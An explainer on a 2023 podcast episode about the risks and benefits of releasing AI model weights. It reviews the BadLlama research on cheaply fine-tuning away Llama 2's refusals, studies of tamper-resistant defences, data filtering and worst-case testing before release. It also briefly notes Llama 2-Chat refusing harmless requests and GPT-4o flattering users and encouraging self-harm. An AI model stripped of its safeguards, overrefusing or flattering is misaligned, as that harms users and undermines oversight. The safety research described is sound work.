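# "The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI": Elizabeth Seger and Jeffrey Ladish on Your Undivided Attention (2023)

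## What was the episode about, and what does "open source" mean for an AI model?

"The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI" is episode 79 of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. The Center released the 39-minute episode on 21 November 2023. It is about whether companies should publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. The hosts were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Their guests were Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. Seger has since moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, where she was director of technology policy by mid-2024.

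On the episode's page, *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology introduces the conversation by asking what it means to open-source AI, and whether doing so opens a Pandora's box of catastrophic risks or is the only way to spread the benefits and dilute the power of big technology companies. The Center also recommends three papers by the guests. In *Democratizing AI*, Seger and four co-authors distinguish four meanings of that phrase. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) weigh the risks and benefits of publishing the most capable models. *BadLlama*, which Ladish co-wrote, describes undoing the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200.

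The page has no transcript, so the best record of the guests' views is those papers and two later interviews with Seger. She gave one to the podcast AXRP (2023) five days after the episode, and the other to Hear This Idea in mid-2024 (*Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*). One remark from the episode survives because the Center corrected it. Seger said that the language model Bloom works in 26 languages, but it works in 46, plus 13 programming languages.

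It is easier to tell that the hosts leaned toward the dangers. Early in 2024 they recorded a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, Harris mentions having done "a big episode on the dangers of open source AI" with Raskin, almost certainly this one. His description leaves out the promise, which the episode's title names alongside the peril.

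### Two releases by Meta

The argument was topical because in February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced LLaMA, a large language model that researchers could apply to download. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers. Meta decided on applications for LLaMA case by case, but about a week after the announcement the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it.

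Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected LLaMA so lightly that it should have expected the model to spread. In their example, OpenAI's ChatGPT refuses to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA writes it. They asked what risk assessment Meta had carried out, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered giving access without handing over the model. The letter is less one-sided than its press release. The senators granted that open models let many more people find and fix weaknesses, and that keeping AI inside a few companies entrenches those companies. They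 still thought that, at this stage, a company could correct and control a centralised model better.

Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time to the general public. Fortune (2023) reported on 18 July that developers anywhere could use it for free, with one unusual condition for very large companies. Meta called the model open source. By the time of the episode, Harris and Zuckerberg had already argued over it at a Senate forum.

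### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good.

Suppose a bookshop wants a model to draft replies to its customers' emails. It could use an application programming interface (API), which sends each email to the developer's servers and returns a draft. The shop never holds the weights, and the developer can filter what comes in and out and close the account of anyone caught writing scams. Or the shop could download the weights of a model such as Llama 2 and run it on its own machine. No outsider would then read the emails or be able to switch the model off.

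If the drafts are too stiff, the shop can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a few hundred of the shop's past replies, which shifts the weights until the drafts sound like the shop. Safety fine-tuning works the same way. Before release, the developer trains the model on harmful requests, such as the note from the false son, paired with refusals. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the ability to write, so anyone who has the weights can keep training the model to strengthen or weaken that tendency. Developers can also offer fine-tuning through an API, but there, as Seger and colleagues point out, they can inspect the examples a customer sends.

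### What a developer can publish

Developers of ordinary software have a fairly simple choice between publishing the source code, the text that programmers write, and keeping it private. An AI model has more parts, and a developer can release each one separately. Seger and colleagues explain what each part lets an outsider do.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
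| Architecture | Code that specifies the model's structure | Alone, learn how to build similar models |
| Trained weights | The final numbers after training | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model very cheaply |
| Inference code | Code that runs the finished model | Use the model directly; programmers can also write their own version |
| Training code | Code that adjusts the weights during training | Train the model from scratch, given data and enough computing power |
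| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | See what went in; with the training code, train the model again |

A developer can also release smaller items, such as intermediate snapshots of the weights, the settings that made training efficient, the code that cleaned the data, and the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers. Each makes the model a little easier to copy or improve.

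The weights matter most in the debate over risk because they are the expensive part to produce. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model in 2023 at between $10 million and $100 million. Someone who has only the code must pay that cost again to train the model, but anyone who gets the weights avoids it. The file of weights is usually smaller than 256 gigabytes, easy to copy and hard to trace. Meta had published LLaMA's code from the start, but few people outside large companies and governments could have afforded to train such a model with it. After the weights leaked, people who had them no longer needed to pay for that training.

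Withholding a model's weights does not stop others from eventually matching its abilities, though, because training gets cheaper. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train at the time. By September 2022, a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000.

Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, arranged the ways to release a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, which Seger and colleagues adopt. Models such as Chinchilla, which DeepMind kept entirely private, are at the closed end. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were available through an API. The first LLaMA was a gated download, meaning that Meta chose who could have it. Llama 2 is one step more open, since anyone may download the main parts while the developer withholds others. GPT-J is at the open end because its makers published the code, weights,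 data and documentation.

The biggest step on this scale is from the API to the download, because a developer can withdraw an API but cannot recall a file. The 2023 paper relies heavily on the argument that a developer cannot undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, or make people install a safer version. By 2024 Seger had softened on this argument. In the Hear This Idea interview she called it overstated, since most people get models and code from a few sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and would struggle to find a model that those sites had removed. That seems right for the casual user who wants to make fake nude pictures of someone. But removing a model would do little to stop a determined attacker, as Seger also said, and the extreme risks in the paper come mainly from determined attackers.

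### Why Llama 2 was not open source

"Open source" has had a formal definition since 1998, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. A software licence must meet ten criteria to qualify. Anyone must be able to get the source code and build on it, and the licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use.

Llama 2 did not qualify as open source because of its licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use the model's output to train other large language models. The first condition affected only a handful of firms, but they were Meta's rivals; Fortune noted that Snapchat had reached 750 million users. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the wider access but rejected the "open source" label, writing that Meta was confusing open source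 with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

Llama 2 is more exactly called an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published anything else. Seger and colleagues knew this but used "open source" loosely, for any model whose architecture and weights are public. They reasoned that once a model is on thousands of private computers, a developer can hardly tell who is breaking the licence, and a person planning serious harm will ignore it.

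That choice makes sense for the peril half of the episode's title but fits the promise half less well. If the hope is that open release will dilute the power of big technology companies, then the licence matters a good deal, because it determines whether a competitor may build a business on the model, and on whose terms. So two people can agree on every fact about Llama 2 and still disagree about whether it was open, depending on whether they have the promise or the peril in mind.

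A harder problem than licensing is that a trained model has no source, as Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source software, explains in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*. People write source code, which others can read to see what the program does and then change. A model's weights are instead produced by training, and nobody can tell how the model works by reading them. When the weights are published, outsiders can run and alter the model, but they get very little of the insight that published code would give them.

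The Open Source Initiative therefore had to decide what takes the place of source code, and in late 2024, a year after the episode, it approved a definition of open-source AI. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make that possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (InfoQ, 2024).

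The wording on data in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is a compromise, because developers may have no right to republish the books, web pages or medical records in a training set. The organisation asks developers to share all the training data they legally can and to describe the rest.

Few well-known models meet the new definition. Slides from a European open-source group, OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025), list the research models Pythia, Amber and OLMo among the examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the many commercial models that do not comply. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Granite, from IBM, have a standard open-source licence, which would have been enough under the old test for software. Presumably they fall short on the data and the training code. Llama's licence is also a problem, as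 the Open Source Initiative said in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licences of the Llama 3 series failed even without the new definition.

People still use these terms in different ways. Meeker, speaking to Stanford Law School well after the definition came out, still called the data "the sticking point" and did not know of any model that she would call fully open source. Her standard is stricter than the one behind the list of research models above, and the two differ on whether a good description of the data can replace the data itself. She thought that releasing all the data is probably impossible for most of the models that people care about using. "Open weights" is also ambiguous. According to Meeker, some people use it to mean that they may do whatever they like with the model, and many mean only that it is free of charge.

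## What does openness give, and to whom?

Seger favours open-sourcing in most cases. In her AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, from the week before the UK's AI summit in early November 2023, she called it "overwhelmingly good", because open-source software underpins the technology people use every day. She makes an exception for models that could do extreme harm if misused, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or bring down an electricity grid. She thought no model in 2023 was that dangerous, but that one might arrive before long.

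Filan asked whether such a model would also be too dangerous to build. Seger granted that there is a case for stopping altogether, but she doubted the world would agree to stop in time, and thought it easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous models do not spread widely. Her exception therefore depends on a political prediction as well as a judgement of risk. Anyone who thinks a pause is achievable, or who would trust no company with such a model, will see little point in building it and keeping it private.

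Seger and colleagues ask what people hope to gain from openly releasing models that might fall under the exception, and whether a developer could get the same result another way.

### Outside scrutiny

When a developer publishes a model, many more people can look for its faults, including people with expertise that the developer lacks. Seger and colleagues think this matters more for faults that nobody knows to look for than for simple bugs, such as a glitch in the interface, which the developer can easily fix once someone reports them. Users discover some abilities only months after release, when they find the right prompt or connect the model to other software. Others appear only after fine-tuning, so a tester who cannot fine-tune the model will miss them.

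One substitute is staged release. The developer puts a small version of the model behind an API, watches how people misuse it, adds protections, and repeats the process with a larger version. Seger told Filan that this can also be a slow and careful way to open-source a model. If months pass without trouble, the developer publishes the weights. If every stage needs new filters, the developer should take that as a warning, since people who download the model can remove them. But competitors may win customers in the meantime, unless regulation makes the whole industry wait.

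Developers can also give chosen testers access to a model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. For tests that involve fine-tuning, Seger and colleagues suggest a research API, which would give vetted outsiders more freedom than ordinary customers have, or a gated download like Meta's for the first LLaMA. The gated download looks like the weakest of these options, because one careless recipient can make the model public, and LLaMA leaked quickly.

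A third possibility is to pay the public to report problems. OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but they revealed little that its own testers had missed. Perhaps those testers were thorough, or perhaps outsiders find little when they can only type prompts, in which case paying for reports is a poor replacement for publishing the weights. Seger said in the interview that, of the benefits in the paper, scrutiny probably gains the most from real openness.

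### Faster research and wider development

Openness greatly benefits people who build products on a model. They can fine-tune it for their own customers and test the result as often as they like. Because open-source developers had little computing power, they also drove advances in fine-tuning methods that need less of it. A developer that doesn't publish its weights can still let others connect their services through plug-ins that it reviews first, or give the weights to companies whose identity and plans it has checked, with a unique fingerprint in each copy.

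Openness does much less to advance the most capable models. Seger and colleagues cite a projection that training one will cost $1 billion to $10 billion within years, and free access to existing models does not cover that cost. But openness lets students and small laboratories learn AI development, which gives universities and regulators more people to hire. Seger and colleagues would count faster progress at the frontier as a benefit only if it does more good than harm.

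Safety researchers need different kinds of access for different work. They often need only an API to measure what a model can do, but they usually have to fine-tune it to make it follow people's values better. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, need access to its weights. Seger and colleagues play down the need for weights because the interpretability methods of 2023 did not yet work on the largest models. Filan objected that some researchers want to know how models change as they grow, which they cannot learn from small models. He mentioned a compromise in which a company shares some of a model's internal calculations but not its weights.

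Filan also brought up KataGo, an open-source Go program. Colleagues of his had found easy tricks that beat it despite otherwise poor play. Its developers tried to fix these weaknesses, and the researchers tested the fixes. The researchers could have found the tricks without the weights, by playing the program over and over, but running a huge number of games on their own computers was far more practical than sending each move across the internet. Work that is possible through an API may still be too slow or too expensive for a university group, and a good substitute for openness would have to solve that problem too.

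Seger thought that alternatives to open-sourcing could recover the vast majority of the benefit to safety research, because outsiders often lack the computing power to run the largest models. She and her colleagues also suggested that companies could commit a share of their profits or research hours to safety, and that sponsors could offer prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs. She admitted that these alternatives are hard work because they need funding, organisation and cooperation, whereas open-sourcing delivers its benefits all at once.

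### Who controls AI

The Carnegie Council introduced a later interview with Seger by asking whether open-source AI is more dangerous than AI under the control of "an oligopoly of corporations". Open-source software gives some reason to hope that open models might reduce the big AI companies' control. Volunteers and companies built free operating systems on Linux that compete with Windows and macOS.

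Seger and colleagues expect a weaker effect, partly because training is expensive. A company that gives its model away can also use outsiders' improvements in its own products and recruit people who already know its tools. By that reasoning, Meta may gain influence by publishing Llama. They add that open-source developers are fairly similar in income, culture, gender and geography, so giving them power is different from giving it to the public.

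Their alternatives directly address who makes the decisions. Companies could put hard questions to citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, or set up oversight boards with public representatives. They could also give a "golden share", which outvotes all other shares, to a trust run by a random sample of the public. Governments could require companies to get permission before releasing a large model. All but the last of these ideas rely on companies giving up power voluntarily. Meta has run public deliberations and OpenAI has funded experiments with them, but companies can still ignore what the public tells them.

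Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks thoroughly before release, including what someone could do by fine-tuning the model.
3. They should work out why they want to open-source it, and whether a less risky method would serve the same purpose.
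4. Standards bodies, developers and open-source communities should agree on when it is safe to publish each component.
5. Governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high, through liability, licences or fines.

They also warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. The paper has about 25 authors and, according to a note at the front, not all of them endorse every claim. When Filan mentioned this, Seger said it applied to her too, so the interview is the better guide to her own views.

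### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI. Seger, Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel, Divya Siddarth and Allan Dafoe wrote *Democratising AI* (2023) partly because they suspected that this often just meant "use our product". They distinguish four things that people mean by it:

- Democratising use means making AI easier for more people to use, for example with lower prices or a simpler interface.
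- Democratising development means letting more people help to design and build it.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money, through taxes or through a company's promise to give away part of any enormous windfall.
- Democratising governance means giving more people a say in decisions about AI.

People can have the use of an AI system without sharing in the money it makes. Filan imagined everyone in the world paying $100 a year for GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers. Everyone could use it, but GitHub would get all the subscription money.

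The sharpest conflict is between governance and development. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Seger gives the example of Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company trusted the community more than a centralised, unelected entity. Yet Stability AI was itself an unelected company, and it decided for everybody that a tool that could make art but also fake, damaging pictures of real people should be freely available. A democratic process might have decided otherwise, since voters and parliaments often impose restrictions, such as speed limits and limits on access to guns and medicines.

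The same complaint applies to closed companies, since nobody voted on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's weights either. But withholding a model leaves the public more choice, provided that someone eventually consults them. A parliament could later order a company to publish a model, but it could not reliably take back one that thousands of people had copied.

Seger does not think any of the four is good in itself. Wider access to a dangerous model helps nobody, and public deliberation takes too much time and money to use for every question. Filan raised the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that we should democratize the institutions that use AI, such as a police force with facial recognition, rather than the AI itself. Seger agreed, but said she would still count rules for how the police use AI as part of AI governance.

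### BLOOM

The language model BLOOM, which Seger mentioned in the episode, is a good test case because its makers explicitly set out to democratise the technology. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up to BigScience, the collaboration behind the model. They included linguists, philosophers and lawyers as well as programmers, and hundreds of them contributed directly.

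That is an unusually democratic way to develop a large model. When BigScience began, Le Scao and colleagues knew of only one other non-corporate organisation outside China that was building large language models, EleutherAI. A French public grant of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer made the project possible. If the participants had only had a company's published weights, they could have adapted a finished model, but they could not have chosen its training data.

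They chose text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, when most large models learned mainly from English. This opened the model to people other developers had neglected, although BLOOM may not write all 46 languages well. BLOOM is also hard to run. Its 176 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a user would need at least five 80-gigabyte chips, compared with two for the largest Llama 2.

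BLOOM does less to spread profits. A business can build on it without paying its makers, but people without such a business get no share of the profits.

The participants governed the project by an ethical charter they wrote together. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by BLOOM contributors, argues that such charters tend to be vague and ineffective when they aim to be universal, and work better when written for a particular project at its start. BigScience also released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain harmful uses and so breaks the Open Source Initiative's rule against excluding fields of use. The participants' process was more democratic than Stability AI's, but they were unelected volunteers, and most of the people the model might affect had no part in the decision to restrict its use.

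### Access that depends on permission

Defenders of open release have a strong objection to the alternatives, because whoever grants access can also withdraw it. A company can retire a model, change its terms or shut out a critic. Seger regards the power to withdraw a model as a safety measure, but it also threatens a scientist halfway through a study or a business that has built its service on an API.

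Researchers chosen by a company are also not fully independent. Seger and colleagues concede that companies may pick "friendly" auditors and favour partners who help their business. They borrow the phrase "independence by permissions" for academics who do good work on their own but can study only what the company lets them access. Outsiders may not even know what to ask for. In one case they cite, researchers trying to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions had to leave out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether both had started from the same base model.

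Their remedy is an independent body that decides who gets access. In the interview, Seger compared it to the organisations that award grants for environmental research. They also want governments to consider compulsory audits. An independent body would reduce favouritism, but researchers would still have to ask it for access. With a downloaded model, someone can try an idea that sounds odd to a committee without needing its approval.

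Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, made a similar argument about countries when he warned on Lawfare that if the United States cuts off open technology, China and others will start to fill the gap. In that case, a restriction would mainly change whose models people depend on.

By 2026, ordinary users had a real alternative to closed models. StationLM's *Intelligent Machines 879* (2026), a summary of a July podcast with Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that open-weight models now match closed ones for about 80% of everyday uses, and that businesses are moving towards using them in working products. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so its estimate may be too high. If it is roughly right, most people could switch when a company raises its prices or closes their account, and having that option protects even those who never download a model.

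It also suggests that Seger's exception would take little away from ordinary users for now, since they rarely need the most capable models. That could change, because she and her colleagues define the exception by how dangerous a model is rather than how it ranks against other models. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, so as open-weight models improve, more of them may fall under the exception.

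Researchers find it harder to switch to another model. Those who want to know how language models work in general can study an open-weight model, and Filan noted in 2023 that a lot of interpretability work already used them. But nobody can find out whether a particular closed model is safe by studying a different one. The models Seger would withhold are the ones that most need outside scrutiny, which would then depend on permission from the companies that built them. Her exception is therefore much easier to accept if the independent body exists first and has the legal power to demand access.

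## Do a model's safeguards survive the release of its weights?

If a model kept refusing dangerous requests after people downloaded it, Seger would have far less reason to make an exception for dangerous models. Ladish's research tested whether models keep refusing.

### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training for Llama 2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for conversation.

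Annotators wrote requests meant to provoke harmful answers, on subjects such as terrorism, self-harm and medical advice, and then wrote a safe reply for the model to give to each. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these examples because the model's own safe replies were by then often more detailed than the annotators'.

In the second stage, the annotators wrote more requests of this kind, compared several of the model's replies to each, and chose the safest. Meta trained a separate model on these choices to score replies for safety, then adjusted Llama 2-Chat so that its replies scored higher. Researchers call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback.

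Finally, Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of harmful requests, which made the replies safer. It then trained the model to give these safer replies without the instruction.

The result was a very cautious model, which sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained a word like "bomb". But all three stages changed how the model replies and left its knowledge largely intact. Meta had also chosen not to filter the original training text aggressively, partly because a model trained on hate speech is easier to adapt for detecting it. If that text contained dangerous information, Llama 2-Chat may well have learned it before Meta trained the model not to pass it on.

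Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer screen requests and replies. The only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which further training can undo.

### Undoing the training for under $200

Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) wrote in *unRLHF*, a blog post of 12 October, that they could cheaply remove a model's refusals, "thus making a case against open-sourcing model weights". The full paper, *BadLlama*, followed on 31 October, three weeks before the episode. In it, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported that they had undone the safety fine-tuning of Llama 2-Chat 13B, the version with 13 billion weights, for less than $200. They did not publish the altered model, its training data or their method.

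They compared the original model, their altered copy, BadLlama, and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2 that other developers had published. On AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, the original refused 99%, the published variant 13% and BadLlama 2%. With three tries at each instruction, BadLlama refused none.

The team acknowledged that AdvBench was a weak test. It contained 24 slight variations on how to build a bomb, and the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". So they wrote a second set of 783 requests in seven categories, including weapons, cybercrime and harassment, and hired three people to judge the replies without knowing which model had produced them. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. It did about as well as the original model on eight tests of general ability, though slightly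 worse on most.

In a companion study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) extended the result to the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They found that their altered copy refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions and 5 of their own 783 requests, 744 of which the original had refused. The altered copy scored a percentage point higher than the original on each of two general tests.

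Ladish and his co-authors set out to argue against open release, so it matters that others have found the same. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI brought the refusal rate of the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, close to zero while keeping its abilities intact.

Ladish's argument relies on the difference in cost between training a model and removing its safeguards. The team estimated that the computing time to train Llama 2 13B from scratch cost roughly $550,000, and the whole Llama 2 family about $5 million. Few people can afford that, but many can afford the $200 needed to remove the safeguards. By 2024 that price had dropped to under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, according to *Badllama 3* (2024).

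Gade and colleagues concluded that safety fine-tuning does not effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public. They urged developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing it, because they expected later models to be much more capable of harm, possibly including helping people make weapons of mass destruction. This conclusion is narrower than the blog post's case against open-sourcing, and the evidence supports it better. The experiments show that a developer should judge a model as if it never refused. Whether to release it depends on what it could do without refusals, which the experiments hardly tested.

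### Willing is not the same as able

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but the answers it does give can still be wrong. Gade and colleagues also asked one person to rate how useful each reply was, and that person rated BadLlama's between moderately and very helpful. But instructions for making a weapon can seem helpful to a reader and still fail in the laboratory. Lermen and colleagues themselves described the misuse risk from the models of the time as limited.

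In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research group FAR.AI calculates a model's effective score by multiplying its score on a test of hazardous biology by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. A model that gets 60% of the questions right but complies with only 1 request in 100 has an effective score of 0.6%. If someone removed all its refusals, that score would rise to 60%. A model that got half as many questions right would rise to only 30%.

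This gap grows with model size, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a November guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. That supports Ladish's worry about later models. Removing refusals from Llama 2 may have done little damage, but the same cheap alteration matters more in a model that contains more knowledge.

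Tampering can also severely reduce a model's abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that making Qwen3-8B as compliant as possible cut its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to anything and still be of little use to a criminal. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

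### Fine-tuning through an API

Closed models have a similar weakness, because some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tiny set of examples was enough to weaken an OpenAI model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a bookshop that trains a model on its own polite emails may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

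A developer that has not released a model's weights can still monitor the model, and repair or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Seger co-wrote, contrasts two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

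Monitoring can fail too, because attackers can disguise harmful training examples as innocent ones. But an API gives the developer repeated chances to catch them.

### Refusals that resist further training

Since 2023, researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some simulate attacks during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe after a real one. Others scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text so that an attacker has less to recover.

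Researchers often measure these defences by how many steps they withstand, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred when other teams run the attacks.

Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. They scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One of those defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, TAR also reduced the model's score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18, so few people would want to download the defended version.

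The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. After some tuning, one called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help against accidents like the bookshop's, but someone who can run a weak attack can usually run a strong one. Under the strong attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every defence tested this way. Most of the models in the study were small, with no more than 8 billion weights, though two larger ones were about as easy to alter in early tests.

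New designs keep appearing. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), for example, aims to prevent later training from teaching a released model one chosen ability, while keeping the model useful for everything else. Given how earlier designs fared, the most important test will be whether the new ones withstand attacks by outsiders.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

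An attacker should find it harder to bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing material related to biological weapons from the training text and then training models from scratch.

The filter first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two terms on the list, a small language model checked whether it should be removed. More than 90% of documents never needed this second check, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

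The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and about equally well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology. Filtering still limited what they learned after 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

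O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The harmless stand-in documents and questions they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering greatly changes Ladish's comparison of costs, because an attacker would have to pay for expertise as well as computing time.

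The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, such as a scientific paper. An added defence that scrambles the processing of harmful text blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. It isn't clear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues, a group that overlaps with O'Brien's, point out that experts search better than novices, so a model that knows the field may also search better. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

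Filtering training data seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that only a small share of documents contain, but it does not reliably make a model less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests. A model trained without material on attacking computers would also be little help in defending them.

OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. But the comparison mainly tests the halving. A student who reads half the textbooks on a subject still learns a good deal of it, so the result is weak evidence against removing a topic almost completely. Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences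 available, but note that researchers do not yet know which training text produces which ability.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that cannot stop people from altering its model can still find out before release what the altered versions could do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

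They tested whether the altered model reached the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It roughly matched o3 on tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

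BadLlama lacked this kind of evidence, which shows what a model can do once it no longer refuses. The evidence can go out of date, though, because the weights stay available while attackers' tools and data improve. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the danger even at the time, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also warn that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at the same pace. A series of releases could reach that level gradually, without any single one standing out.

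Other developers have been slow to follow. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were calling the test a necessary step. They also describe how Z.AI, which co-wrote their guide, released GLM-5.3 that August. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

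Thinking Machines, another developer of open-weight models, also commits to safety testing and staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. One way would be to train certain abilities into separate modules that the developer can withhold at release, but researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

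## How much danger does open release add, and what has happened since 2023?

Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg argued about the dangers of Llama 2 on 13 September 2023, ten weeks before the episode. Senator Chuck Schumer had invited them to a closed-door forum on AI, attended by most of the US Senate. Harris said he had asked engineers to test the model and that, after some prompting, it had described in detail how to make anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris disagreed and said that any guide on YouTube would be less detailed than what Llama 2 gave.

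Two senators who were there and another person familiar with the meeting told reporters this. Six days later, in the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris and Raskin told listeners how it felt to criticise the model in front of Zuckerberg.

Nothing in the senators' accounts indicates that an expert had checked Llama 2's instructions. But Zuckerberg's objection would apply even if they were correct, because a model adds little danger by repeating instructions that people can easily find elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

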